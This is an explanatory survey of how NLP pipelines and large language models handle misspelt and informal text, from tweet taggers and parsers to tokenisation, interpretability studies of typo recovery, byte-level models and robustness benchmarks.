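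The other reason is that the tagger became much worse at guessing how to label unknown words. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (Derczynski, Maynard and colleagues, 2014) found that the widely used Stanford tagger labelled 90.5% of unknown words correctly in news but 26.6% in tweets. The share of sentences with every word labelled correctly fell from 56.8% to 4.2%. Unknown words in newspapers are typically capitalised names or technical terms with regular endings, so the tagger can use the capital letter or the ending as a clue. Such clues mostly don't help with words like "finna" or "teh".

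### Capital letters mattered more than spelling

Entity recognisers could also mistake unknown capitalised words for names. Ritter and colleagues ran the Stanford recogniser on a tweet that began "Yess! Yess!" and announced a Nintendo console. The program labelled both instances of "Yess" as organisations and the first "Nintendo" as a place. An unknown capitalised word like "Yess" would usually have been a name in a newspaper.

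To find out how much capitals mattered, Derczynski and colleagues ran the same recogniser on news text and on two altered versions of it. On the original text, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of the real names that it found) were both about 89%. For the first altered version, they misspelt words by changing one letter at random, until more than 40% of the words were missing from a dictionary. Precision and recall each fell by only about four points. For the second, they kept the original spelling but put everything in lower case. Precision was still 81.7%, but recall fell to 4.1%.

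People can read lower-case news without much trouble, so nearly all of this loss is due to the recogniser. It was trained on text in which capitals were so reliable that it needed little else. This suggests that in the example sentence, the lower-case "a" in "apple" did more than "teh" and "fone" to keep the recogniser from identifying the company.

Real tweets show the same pattern. Derczynski and colleagues used three collections, and the recogniser scored by far its highest F1 (73.5) on the one with the most unknown words (33.5%). Writers in that collection left only 6.4% of names in lower case, compared with 14.3% and 17.3% in the other two and 1.1% in news. The collection may also have been easier in other ways, since its names tended to appear in well-formed tweets.

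Cherry and Guo read 100 tweets to see what had gone wrong in their basic system. Informal language had caused 11 errors, fewer than they expected. Misleading capitals accounted for 31 of the errors that their improved system corrected.

### From wrong tags to wrong parses

Parsers did worse on tweets both because tweets differed from their training text and because the part-of-speech tags they received were less accurate. Foster and colleagues separated the two effects by running Malt, a parser trained on news, on about half of 519 tweet sentences whose parses they had corrected by hand. They ran it first with a tagger's output and then with the correct tags. They scored the parser by the percentage of words it attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

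| Input to the parser | News | Tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags from a tagger | 88.0 | 67.3 | 20.7 |
| Correct tags | 90.0 | 78.3 | 11.6 |

Giving the parser correct part-of-speech tags raised its score by 2 points on news and 11 on tweets, which closed a little under half of the gap between them. The rest of the gap presumably arose because the parser was not trained on constructions common in tweets, such as sentences with no subject ("watchng american dad").

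One of the sentences was "i heart beltran", in which a baseball fan declares love for a player. The tagger labelled "i" as a foreign word and both "heart" and "beltran" as nouns. Because no word was tagged as a verb, the parser treated "beltran" as the main word and "i" and "heart" as its modifiers, so the statement became a name with a description in front. This is the same failure as in the invented parse of "apple finna drop" in the previous section, but it happened in a real system.

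Other parsers had the same problem. Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011) tested four news-trained parsers in *From News to Comment*, and all four lost about 20 points on tweets. They lost 10 to 12 points on football forum posts, although those sentences were longer. The forum posts had a smaller share of unknown words (6.8%), and the taggers made fewer mistakes on them.

### What retraining on tweets gained

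The obvious remedy was to train the tools on the kind of text they would have to handle. Ritter and colleagues labelled 800 tweets by hand and built a new tagger, which they trained on several combinations of text:

| Labelled training text | Accuracy on tweets |
|---|---|
| News (Stanford tagger) | 80.1% |
| News (new tagger) | 81.3% |
| Tweets | 85.3% |
| News and online chat | 86.9% |
| News and tweets | 87.3% |
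| News, chat and tweets | 88.3% |

A tagger trained on about 12,000 words of tweets did better than one trained on 50,000 words of news. Chat was a good substitute for tweets, since training on news and chat together worked better than training on tweets alone. Training on all three produced 41% fewer errors than the Stanford tagger, but accuracy was still well below 97%.

The new tagger also used 52 million unlabelled tweets. A clustering program grouped words that occurred in similar contexts, and one group contained "2moro", "tmrw", "tomoz" and dozens of other spellings of "tomorrow". The tagger can then apply what it has learned about other words in the group to "2moro", which addresses the unknown-word problem without a hand-written list of spellings.

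Retraining reduced some errors much more than others. The Stanford tagger had labelled 39% of interjections as common nouns, while the new tagger mislabelled only 5% that way. But the share of proper nouns labelled as common nouns barely fell, from 13.0% to 12.5%. A tagger can learn from example tweets that "lol" is an interjection, but proper nouns remain hard to identify because capital letters in tweets are unreliable.

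For entity recognition, Ritter and colleagues labelled 2,400 tweets and combined them with Freebase, a large public database of names. A tweet such as "KKTNY in 45min" has too little context to show what "KKTNY" is. Across 60 million tweets, however, the name often appeared near "watching" and "premieres", which suggested a television show (it was *Kourtney & Kim Take New York*). Pooling evidence across tweets let the system classify names that were missing from Freebase or listed there under several types. For people, places and organisations, F1 rose from 0.29 with the Stanford recogniser to 0.59 with their system.

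Later tests make that doubling look less secure. Ritter and colleagues had trained and tested on different parts of the same sample of tweets. When Derczynski and colleagues ran the rebuilt recogniser on two other collections, it had F1 scores of 35.0 and 70.6, lower than the news-trained Stanford recogniser's 40.3 and 73.5. The comparison is imperfect because the collections used different categories and the researchers had to convert between them. Still, much of the original gain seems to have been specific to one sample of tweets. The people, shows and products that users mention also change quickly, so a recogniser trained on last year's tweets goes out of date.

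Cherry and Guo's evidence is firmer, because two of their three test sets came from later tweets that other people had labelled. Their basic recogniser, trained on news, had an F1 of 84.3 on news and an average of 28.0 on tweets. They then added 1,000 labelled tweets, 98 million unlabelled ones, or both. The system learned word clusters and word vectors from the unlabelled tweets. Word vectors are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

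| Labelled training text | F1 without unlabelled tweets | F1 with unlabelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 14,041 news sentences | 28.0 | 43.6 |
| 1,000 tweets | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Both, weighted equally | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| Both, with news at a hundredth of the weight | No consistent gain | 62.4 |

The unlabelled tweets helped most, and the first 12.5 million or so gave most of the benefit. Once they were included, news data added little. Names are more frequent in news, so a system trained on it tended to find too many names in tweets, and adding news at full weight lowered the score. The best score on tweets was still more than 20 points below the score on news. Learning from raw text also introduced a new kind of mistake, such as labelling the town of Corbin as a person because "corbin" is usually a person's name, even though the word before it was "in".

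### Better early stages did not always help

Parsing gained 11 points from correct tags, but entity recognition gained much less from improvements to earlier stages. Derczynski and colleagues switched the recogniser ANNIE from a news tagger to a Twitter tagger. Its precision for people rose from 26% to 28%, its recall stayed at 21%, and its results for places didn't change. ANNIE works mainly by looking names up in lists, so it makes little use of tags. Ritter and colleagues' recogniser did use them, but output from all the earlier stages raised its F1 for finding the boundaries of names only from 0.63 to 0.67.

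Normalisation didn't help much either. Without it, a Stanford named-entity recogniser trained partly on tweets had an F1 of 49.1. A hand-made list of corrections lowered this to 47.6, and a program that corrected words by spelling and sound raised it to 49.3. Programs of this kind also introduced errors, changing "untalented" to "talented", "armwarmers" to "armorers", and the disease in "She has Huntington's" to Huntingdon, an English town. Capitals caused so many of the recogniser's errors that correcting the spelling could probably never have helped much.

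The last stage in this pipeline was entity linking, which decides which person, place or thing a name refers to. The best system, which included components adapted to Twitter, got about two thirds of its proposed links right. The errors were partly due to tweets that gave too little context. Derczynski and colleagues had experts do the same task, and the experts could not agree on which of many places "at Chapel Hill" referred to in one tweet. In another tweet, "Russian Navy" was a shade of nail varnish. The writer's followers may have known such things from earlier messages, but a system that reads one tweet at a time lacks that context, so a wrong answer about Chapel Hill is a different kind of failure from missing a name because it isn't capitalized.

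### Taggers and African American English

Training on tweets helps with the varieties of English that the sample contains. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) studied African American English in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*. They collected 79,396 tweets using 25 pairs of spellings, such as "skreet" and "street" or "brotha" and "brother", in which the first spelling reflects a pronunciation associated with the dialect. Part-of-speech taggers were significantly less accurate on tweets with features of the dialect.

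Taggers adapted to Twitter, like those trained on news, did worse on tweets in the dialect than on other tweets. Their training tweets probably contained too little of the dialect, since they should have handled both groups about equally well if informality were the only problem. Spelling and grammar could both have contributed. "Skreet" is an unknown word, while leaving out "is" removes a word that would have helped the tagger recognise what follows. The comparison doesn't show which did more harm.

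Spelling is also an imperfect sign of who is writing. About one in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter came from people quoting the pronunciation or commenting on it. Still, Jørgensen and colleagues concluded that linguists could not yet use off-the-shelf tools to study the dialect's grammar on a large scale, and they asked whether language technology was systematically putting the dialect's speakers at a disadvantage.

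At the same noisy-text workshop, O'Connor (2015) gave a talk called *Is a minority dialect "noisy text"?* The answer affects the choice of remedy. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, describes two main responses to unusual text: normalisation, which changes the text to suit the tools, and domain adaptation, which changes the tools to suit the text. Normalisation would replace "finna", while adaptation would train the tools to handle it, which requires suitable examples. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2016) used adaptation for part-of-speech tagging in *Learning a POS tagger for AAVE-like language* (AAVE stands for African American Vernacular English). Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor worked on parsing tweets in both African American and mainstream American English.

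### Topic classifiers barely suffered

Some older systems handled misspellings well. In *How Much Noise Is Too Much*, Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues (2007) added simulated spelling errors to documents and tested two standard kinds of classifier on sorting them by topic. To the researchers' surprise, accuracy fell little or not at all even with 40% of the words altered.

One of the two, naive Bayes, shows why. It scores each topic by adding up evidence from all the words in a document:

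score(topic) = log P(topic) + sum over all words of [count of the word × log P(word | topic)]

P(topic) is how common the topic is, and P(word | topic) is how often the word occurs in documents about it. The classifier doesn't use neighbouring words or grammar. Suppose an article contains 20 words that point to sport and 5 that point to business. If errors alter 40% of words at random, about 12 sport words and 3 business words remain, and the classifier still easily picks sport. The chance of losing all 20 sport words is 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. Most altered words also become strings that the classifier has never seen and can ignore, so they remove evidence but add little false evidence.

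This protection comes from redundancy, since the document contains the same information many times over. A tagger lacks that redundancy because it must label every word using only the word itself and a few neighbours. If only one clue identifies the right label, errors at the same rate remove that clue 40% of the time.

The older systems that failed on noisy text were therefore mainly taggers, entity recognisers and parsers, which had to get individual words right, and programs that relied on their output. Classifiers that combined evidence from a whole document were much less affected, provided that the document was long and the errors were random. The average tweet in Baldwin and colleagues' collections had about 12 words and the average blog post about 148, so even a topic classifier had far less evidence to use in a tweet. Classifiers also had little defence against spammers who deliberately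 misspelt the words that would have identified a message as spam.

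## How a language model gets from a misspelt string to the intended word

A tagger from 2011 had no entry for "fone" and had to guess from the neighbouring words. A large language model can always process "fone", because its tokeniser splits any unfamiliar string into smaller pieces in its vocabulary. But those pieces may have little to do with the intended word, so the model has to infer the word from them. Researchers have traced much of this process in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

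### How one typo changes the tokens

The most common kind of tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, explain. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text. It joins them into a new unit, then repeats the search until the vocabulary is big enough. Suppose the text contains only "phone" (10 times), "one" (8 times), "on" (5 times) and "photo" (3 times):

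| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + n | 23 | on |
| 2 | on + e | 18 | one |
| 3 | p + h | 13 | ph |
| 4 | ph + one | 10 | phone |

The tokeniser applies the same joins, in the same order, to any new text. "phone" becomes one token. If the writer swaps the last two letters, only the third join applies, so "phoen" becomes "ph", "o", "e" and "n". "fone" becomes "f" and "one", which in this tiny vocabulary is also the token for the number.

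Typos have the same effect on real vocabularies, which are far larger. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues give the example of "young", which is a single token, whereas the tokeniser splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg".

The model receives each token as a number in its vocabulary, not as letters, and looks up the vector it learned for that token in training. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that, as a result, if "person" is a single token, "peorsn" may as well be an arbitrary new item to the model, although a reader sees the same six letters in both.

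The way a word is split can cause a model to misread it even when it is spelled correctly. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, the word "advanced" split in two different ways. When the pieces were "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted almost the same next tokens as for the whole word, including "technology". When they were "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Both splits contain the same letters, so the text lost no information and the error arose in the model.

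### Joining the pieces into a word

An LLM represents each token as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). Each layer adds to every vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from other tokens' vectors, using several attention heads that work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. The feed-forward step runs each vector separately through a small network and adds the result.

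Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model combines the pieces of a split word across its layers. They took words that are normally single tokens, cut them at random places ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and examined the last piece's vector after each layer. They counted "cats" as recovered if the vector for "ts" was closer to the vector for "cats" than to that of any other token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the recovery rate peaked at more than 80% about halfway through the layers.

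The last piece drew heavily on the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and much less after that. Feed-forward steps then supplied the word itself. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted the few feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers, recovery of words such as "eating" fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number at random had little or no effect. In another test, the researchers split a country's name in two and asked the model for its capital. The model was right 88% of the time with no deletions, 74% after random deletions and 41% after the targeted ones.

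Busigin and Pinter separated the two steps by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. They measured the result with cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Llama 2 recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", but recovers "error" badly from "err" and "or". Researchers ran "err" and "or" through the model and replaced the second layer's attention output at the last piece with the one from the "poor" run. Across 6,409 pairs of this kind, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a good representation of the other word in the pair. Both runs end in "or", so the substituted attention output must have carried information about the first piece.

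They also tested pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". For these pairs, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier pieces to the last piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece.

Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Words split into more tokens needed more layers, but not many more. Llama 2 had done most of the reassembly by its third layer for words split into two tokens, and by its seventh for words split into six. A common word that a typo breaks into four tokens is therefore not much harder to reassemble than one broken into three, at least if the tokens still spell the word.

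### Wrong letters are harder than odd splits

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their test on words with typos, made by swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one. At its best layer, Llama 2 7B recovered about 40% of these words, half the rate for correctly spelt words split into random pieces. If a match at any layer counts, it recovered 66% of the words with typos and 93% of the correctly spelt ones. Both tests break words into unfamiliar pieces, so most of the difference probably comes from the wrong letters.

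Some of that difference isn't due to a weakness in the model. Deleting a letter can turn "then" into "the", and no reader could correct that without context. The test is also stricter than most uses of a model. It requires the vector to be closer to the intended word than to every other word in the vocabulary, but a model can give a right answer without meeting that requirement.

Rarer words are at a disadvantage because they take several tokens even when spelled correctly. To test such words, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector for each word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that instructed the model to repeat the word. For 23% of the words, the model failed to produce the right word with the vector from any layer.

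### Misspellings the model has met before

The model may not need to reassemble a common misspelling. If "teh" occurs often enough in the training text, the model can learn from the surrounding words that "teh" is used like "the", much as the clustering program in the previous section put "2moro" and "tomoz" in the same group.

Sperduti and Moreo showed how far this kind of learning can go by training three small versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, on English Wikipedia. They left the text unchanged for the first model. For the second, they put the letters between the first and last of each longer word in alphabetical order, so "they" always became "tehy". For the third, they sorted all the letters, which gave "ehty". The tokeniser built from the second text had single tokens for "tehy" and "shloud", as an ordinary tokeniser does for "they" and "should".

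| Training text | Average score on eight language tasks | With four times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2 | not tested |
| Inner letters sorted | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| All letters sorted | 69.4 | 69.4 |

The second model almost caught up with the first, although the comparison favors the second because the ordinary model got no extra training. A strange spelling seems to do little harm if it is used consistently.

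Accidental typos are inconsistent. The word "phone" has 285 possible single-step typos (4 swaps, 5 deletions, 125 replacements and 151 insertions, counting only lower-case letters), and most of them will be rare in any training text. A model has probably learned common misspellings such as "teh" and "2moro" as words, but probably has to piece "phpne" together. This would fit the finding that MoNoise, the older normalisation program, corrected regular misspellings much better than accidental ones.

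It is still unclear how much of an LLM's tolerance for misspellings comes from having seen them in training. A direct test would be to count how often each misspelling occurs in a model's training text and check whether the model recovers the intended word better when the misspelling is frequent.

### What early tests with scrambled text showed

Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because models can also read strings that hardly anyone has ever typed. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters of words in quiz questions and asked models to restore the text. The table gives the share of the scrambling that each model undid, measured by the number of character edits still needed to reach the original:

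| Model | All letters scrambled | First letter left in place | First and last left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 80% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 37% | 79% | 89% |
| Falcon 180B | 13% | 72% | 88% |

All four models, which are now old, did fairly well when the first and last letters stayed in place. When those letters were scrambled too, Falcon failed almost completely, while GPT-4 did nearly as well as before. According to a popular internet meme, people can read jumbled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. By that standard, GPT-4 could already do something that people find hard.

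In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) also asked models to recover altered words, and GPT-4 beat their human baseline. Surrounding context sometimes made smaller models worse at this, perhaps because it suggested a plausible word other than the original.

### Word form or context

A reader can recover a misspelt word from its remaining letters or from the sentence around it. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied these two clues separately in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They scrambled anywhere from none to all of a word's inner letters, as in "relatinioshp", and replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words with underscores. After each layer, they compared the vector of the word's last piece with the model's vector for the correct word.

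By the last layer, the similarity was nearly 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that recovery rates were only slightly lower when they gave the model a word on its own.

But Wang and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters. The letters of "relatinioshp" fit only one English word, so context isn't needed to identify it. Some short words do need context. "Form" and "from" have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between, so only the rest of the sentence can show which one a scrambled version stands for.

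Sperduti and Moreo counted such collisions in the British National Corpus. When they ignored the order of the inner letters, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words became identical to another word. When they ignored the order of all the letters, 13,904 did, or 1.3%. They conclude that collisions are relatively rare, but they count each distinct word once, even a common one like "from". Multiplying the 13,904 words by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. So about a third of running text is ambiguous without context if all the letters are out of order, and about 2.5% is if only the inner letters are.

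They then removed each of these words from its sentence and checked which of the colliding words BERT rated most likely to fill the gap. It chose correctly about 97% of the time in both conditions. This may partly reflect how common the words are, since always choosing "from" over "form" would usually be right. BERT did badly on some pairs, choosing correctly between "spectre" and "sceptre" only 39% of the time. It also chose "could" over "cloud" in a sentence about an ash cloud. The rest of each sentence was correctly spelt, which makes the task easier than reading a text full of typos.

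The two studies answer different questions, and their results are compatible. Context usually contains enough information to resolve ambiguous cases, but a model can identify a long word without it if most of the letters are in order. A typical typo changes only one or two characters, so models probably rely mainly on word form in ordinary use. Context matters most for short words and for typos that produce another real word.

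### Are there neurons for typos?

Tsuji and colleagues looked for parts of the network that specialise in typos. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They then compared the activity of neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, on three versions of the definition: a clean one, one with a typo, and one spelt correctly but cut by the tokeniser into as many pieces as the typo version. The last version let them distinguish a response to wrong letters from a response to unusual splits.

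A small number of neurons responded much more strongly to typos. Many were in the late layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and in the early layers in Gemma 2. All the models also had many in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models build up the wider context. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these middle-layer neurons use context to repair typos. However, they inferred this from the neurons' location and didn't test it by removing the context, so their evidence on context is weaker than that from Wang and colleagues' experiment.

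Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos had these effects on Gemma 2's accuracy:

| Gemma 2 model | Clean definitions, before and after | Definitions with one typo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 100% → 84% | 86% → 73% |
| 9B | 100% → 93% | 93% → 90% |
| 27B | 100% → 96% | 95% → 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most two points, so the chosen neurons clearly matter. But they matter at least as much for clean text as for text with typos, so the name "typo neurons" is slightly misleading. They seem to be general word-recognition neurons that respond more strongly to odd input.

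The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker still. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 22 heads that reacted most to typos in the largest Gemma model, accuracy on definitions with a typo fell from 95% to 67%. Switching off 22 random heads lowered it further, to 33%. Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently attended to a scrambled word's own pieces, and more so as the scrambling increased. Some of that increase may come from their measure, which adds up the attention to all of a word's pieces, because a scrambled word usually has more of them.

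### What reading left to right prevents

Most LLMs process text in one direction. The vector for each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it:

vector of token i = f(token 1, token 2, …, token i)

In a model that reads only left to right, the vector for "apple" in "apple finna drop teh new fone 2moro" can't depend on "drop" or "fone". If that vector represents the fruit, no later word can change it. BERT reads in both directions, so it could use "fone" to interpret "apple".

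This limitation matters less when the model writes an answer, because the answer comes after the whole sentence. The model can use "apple", "drop" and "fone" together to interpret "apple" as the company, even if the vector for "apple" is still closer to the fruit meaning. The limitation matters more to developers who use an LLM's vectors to label each word, since the label for "apple" would then depend on that word alone.

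The same point helps to explain why studies of context seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues examined the vector at the misspelt word, which can't contain information from later words, so their method could only detect help from earlier ones. GPT-4 processed each scrambled question in full before restoring it, so it could use the words on both sides of each scrambled word.

### Keeping more than one reading open

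In the invented pipeline, the tagger gave "drop" a 55% chance of being a noun and passed only "noun" to the parser, even though "verb" was almost as likely. A language model doesn't have to choose one label and discard the rest at any point. A vector can lie between the vectors for several words, and later layers can move it toward one of them.

Busigin and Pinter's results fit this picture. They varied the strength of the second layer's feed-forward output from zero to its normal level, and the similarity to the correct word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. If the network selected a single stored word, the similarity should have jumped at some point. The smooth rise shows that recovery comes in degrees, but it doesn't prove that a single vector holds two competing words at once, although that would be a natural interpretation.

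Early mistakes can still persist through later layers. Busigin and Pinter used a vector from the third layer of Llama 2 in a simple test to predict whether the model would end up with the right word. Given one clear success and one clear failure, the test ranked them correctly 94% of the time, and 97% when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. So the outcome is often largely settled by the third of 32 layers. This resembles an error cascade inside a single network, except that the later layers receive a full vector and can also draw on the original pieces.

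Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, found further signs of this in maths word problems that a model solved when clean but failed when they contained noise such as typos. They replaced the vectors in one layer with those from the clean version. In Qwen2.5-14B, this restored the right answer in 73% of failures when the layer was in the first third of the network and 42% when it was in the last third. Random vectors restored the answer in 20.5% of cases, so not every recovery was due to removing the noise. Repairs in the early layers also worked best in two smaller models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B.

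### A bigger internal change isn't always worse

Labiosa and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a problem, then measured the distance between a model's clean and noisy averages as one minus their cosine similarity. This distance doesn't necessarily show how badly noise affects the model. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, it started large and shrank by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew, and almost none of it disappeared except when the noise consisted of words that sound alike.

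Phi-3.5 handled typos worse than Llama 3 8B, even though it looks like the model that cleans up its input. On problems with inserted letters, swapped letters or keyboard slips, it kept only 60–72% of its previously correct answers, whereas Llama kept 87–90%. By the last layer, the change in Llama was about five times as large as in Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues also found that the change grew more towards the later layers in larger Qwen models, and larger models usually handle typos better. Later layers are heavily involved in choosing the next words, so some of the change there may reflect different wording that leads to the same answer.

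Such comparisons are also difficult because a misspelling can change the number of tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, and found that keyboard typos and random character changes altered its internal activity more than any other noise they tried, including random words and shuffled tokens. But if "phone" becomes four tokens instead of one, every later token moves three places along, and their measure then compares the vectors of different words. They warn that their figures mix this shift with real changes in what the model represents.

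The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. At a noise rate of 30%, typos changed GPT-2's continuation more than random tokens did (0.80 against 0.58, where 1 means completely different), but random tokens reduced its ability to predict the text more. The two 30% rates also aren't equivalent, because altering 30% of characters affects most words, while replacing 30% of tokens leaves most tokens intact.

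Chan and colleagues also restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. When the noise was random tokens, the heads that helped most tended to be those that copy attended tokens into the prediction, with a correlation of 0.76 across GPT-2's 144 heads. The researchers couldn't run this test on typos because it requires the clean and noisy texts to have the same number of tokens, so the role of copying in recovery from real typos is unknown.

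### Models that read bytes

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the model's input were individual letters. A byte-level model reads text as the bytes computers store, and each English letter is one byte. "phone" and "phoen" are then the same five units with the last two swapped, whereas the tokeniser in the worked example turned them into sequences with no token in common. A typo therefore changes a byte-level model's input only slightly, and the model doesn't have to undo an unlucky split first.

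The drawback of byte-level models is longer input. An English token averages roughly four characters, so a byte-level model has about four times as many positions to process as a token-based one. Attention compares positions in pairs, so the byte-level model needs about sixteen times as many comparisons unless it has some way to shorten the text. In many other scripts, including Hindi's, each character takes three bytes, which makes the input even longer.

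ByT5 (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) processes every byte despite the extra computing. It was more robust to noise than mT5, a similar model that reads tokens, but slower to run. CANINE (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) reads characters and shortens the sequence to a quarter of its length before the main stack of layers, which saves most of the extra computing.

The Byte Latent Transformer, by Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts where the prediction is uncertain, so predictable text is split into fewer patches than unpredictable text. The model roughly matched a token-based Llama 3 model on ordinary tasks for a similar amount of computing. On text with altered characters, it scored several points higher than a token-based model trained on the same amount of data. But a Llama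 model trained on about sixteen times as much data scored about the same on that text, which suggests that more training can partly make up for the character-level detail obscured by tokenisation. H-Net, by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), learns where to place the boundaries as part of its own training, and was also more robust to altered characters than a token-based model.

Reading text as bytes helps only with the part of the problem that tokenisers cause. The model still has to link "fone" to "phone" by sound or from having seen the misspelling before. If someone types "form" for "from", the bytes spell a real word, so the spelling alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

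## Older and newer systems compared on the same noisy text

Misspellings reduce the performance of large language models much less than that of earlier systems, at least in translation and simple classification. This improvement came late. The first neural translation systems that read individual characters failed badly on misspelt text, and BERT and similar models still performed considerably worse on it than on clean text.

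### Neural translation in 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three translation systems that had learned only from clean text. Two of them, charCNN and char2char, read characters, while Nematus read pieces of words made by byte-pair encoding. The scores are in BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation introduced earlier. Its formula is:

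BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. The penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. These are the results for German to English:

| System | Clean text | Real misspellings inserted | Two letters swapped in each longer word | One wrong key in each word |
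|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Reading text as characters helped a little. With wrong-key typos, charCNN kept 18% of its score and Nematus kept 2%, but all three systems became almost useless. Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the real misspellings, and running Google's spellchecker first raised it only to 25.0.

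The noise was very heavy. Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, then replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, which altered about 40% of the German test. Still, people can read text that is at least as badly damaged. A German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence of scrambled words about a Cambridge study, while char2char translated the same sentence as "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

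### BERT and its relatives

Pretrained models were much better than these systems at most language tasks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested how well four of them handled noise: ELMo, which builds words from characters, and the newer BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on labelled examples of a task) and then put one error in each test item.

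In one task, the models sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a distance or a place. RoBERTa's score fell from 93.1 to 60.5 when the questions contained common misspellings, such as "florescent". That 33-point loss was the largest for any of the seven kinds of character noise, which caused an average loss of 17 points. This is surprising because a model is more likely to have seen common misspellings in training than random typos. One possible reason is that this test could use only questions containing a word from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, and those questions may have been harder.

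ELMo and RoBERTa both averaged about 76 on the noisy questions in the same task. ELMo lost only 9 points on average, compared with a much larger drop for RoBERTa, because it started lower, at 84.8. The noise erased RoBERTa's lead but did not put it behind ELMo.

Most of these losses came from model errors on text that people could still understand. Twenty people judged that 94% of the altered texts were understandable and kept their original meaning, although they could see the original next to each one, which made the task easier.

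Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, included an older system that was not built on a pretrained language model. This system, BiDAF, and three newer ones answered questions about Wikipedia passages. This is the 2021 retyping experiment mentioned earlier, in which people also read the questions aloud for a speech recogniser. The table gives F1 scores:

| System | Clean questions | Retyped | Read aloud |
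|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.4 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 83.4 | 73.6 |

BERT scored higher than BiDAF throughout, but speech recognition errors lowered both models' scores by about a fifth. Pretraining had improved question answering but not robustness to this kind of noise. RoBERTa's score fell by only 13%, even though its design is nearly the same as BERT's and it did no better on clean questions.

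Real typing errors lowered scores by 1 to 4 points. Synthetic typos lowered them more, mainly because they altered about 25% of the words, compared with about 9% in the retyped questions. BERT lost 11 points on the synthetic typos. Its loss also depended on which words the typos altered. It lost 6.1 points when they were only in commonly misspelt words, 6.7 when they were only in words such as pronouns and articles, and 11.7 when they were only in nouns and adjectives.

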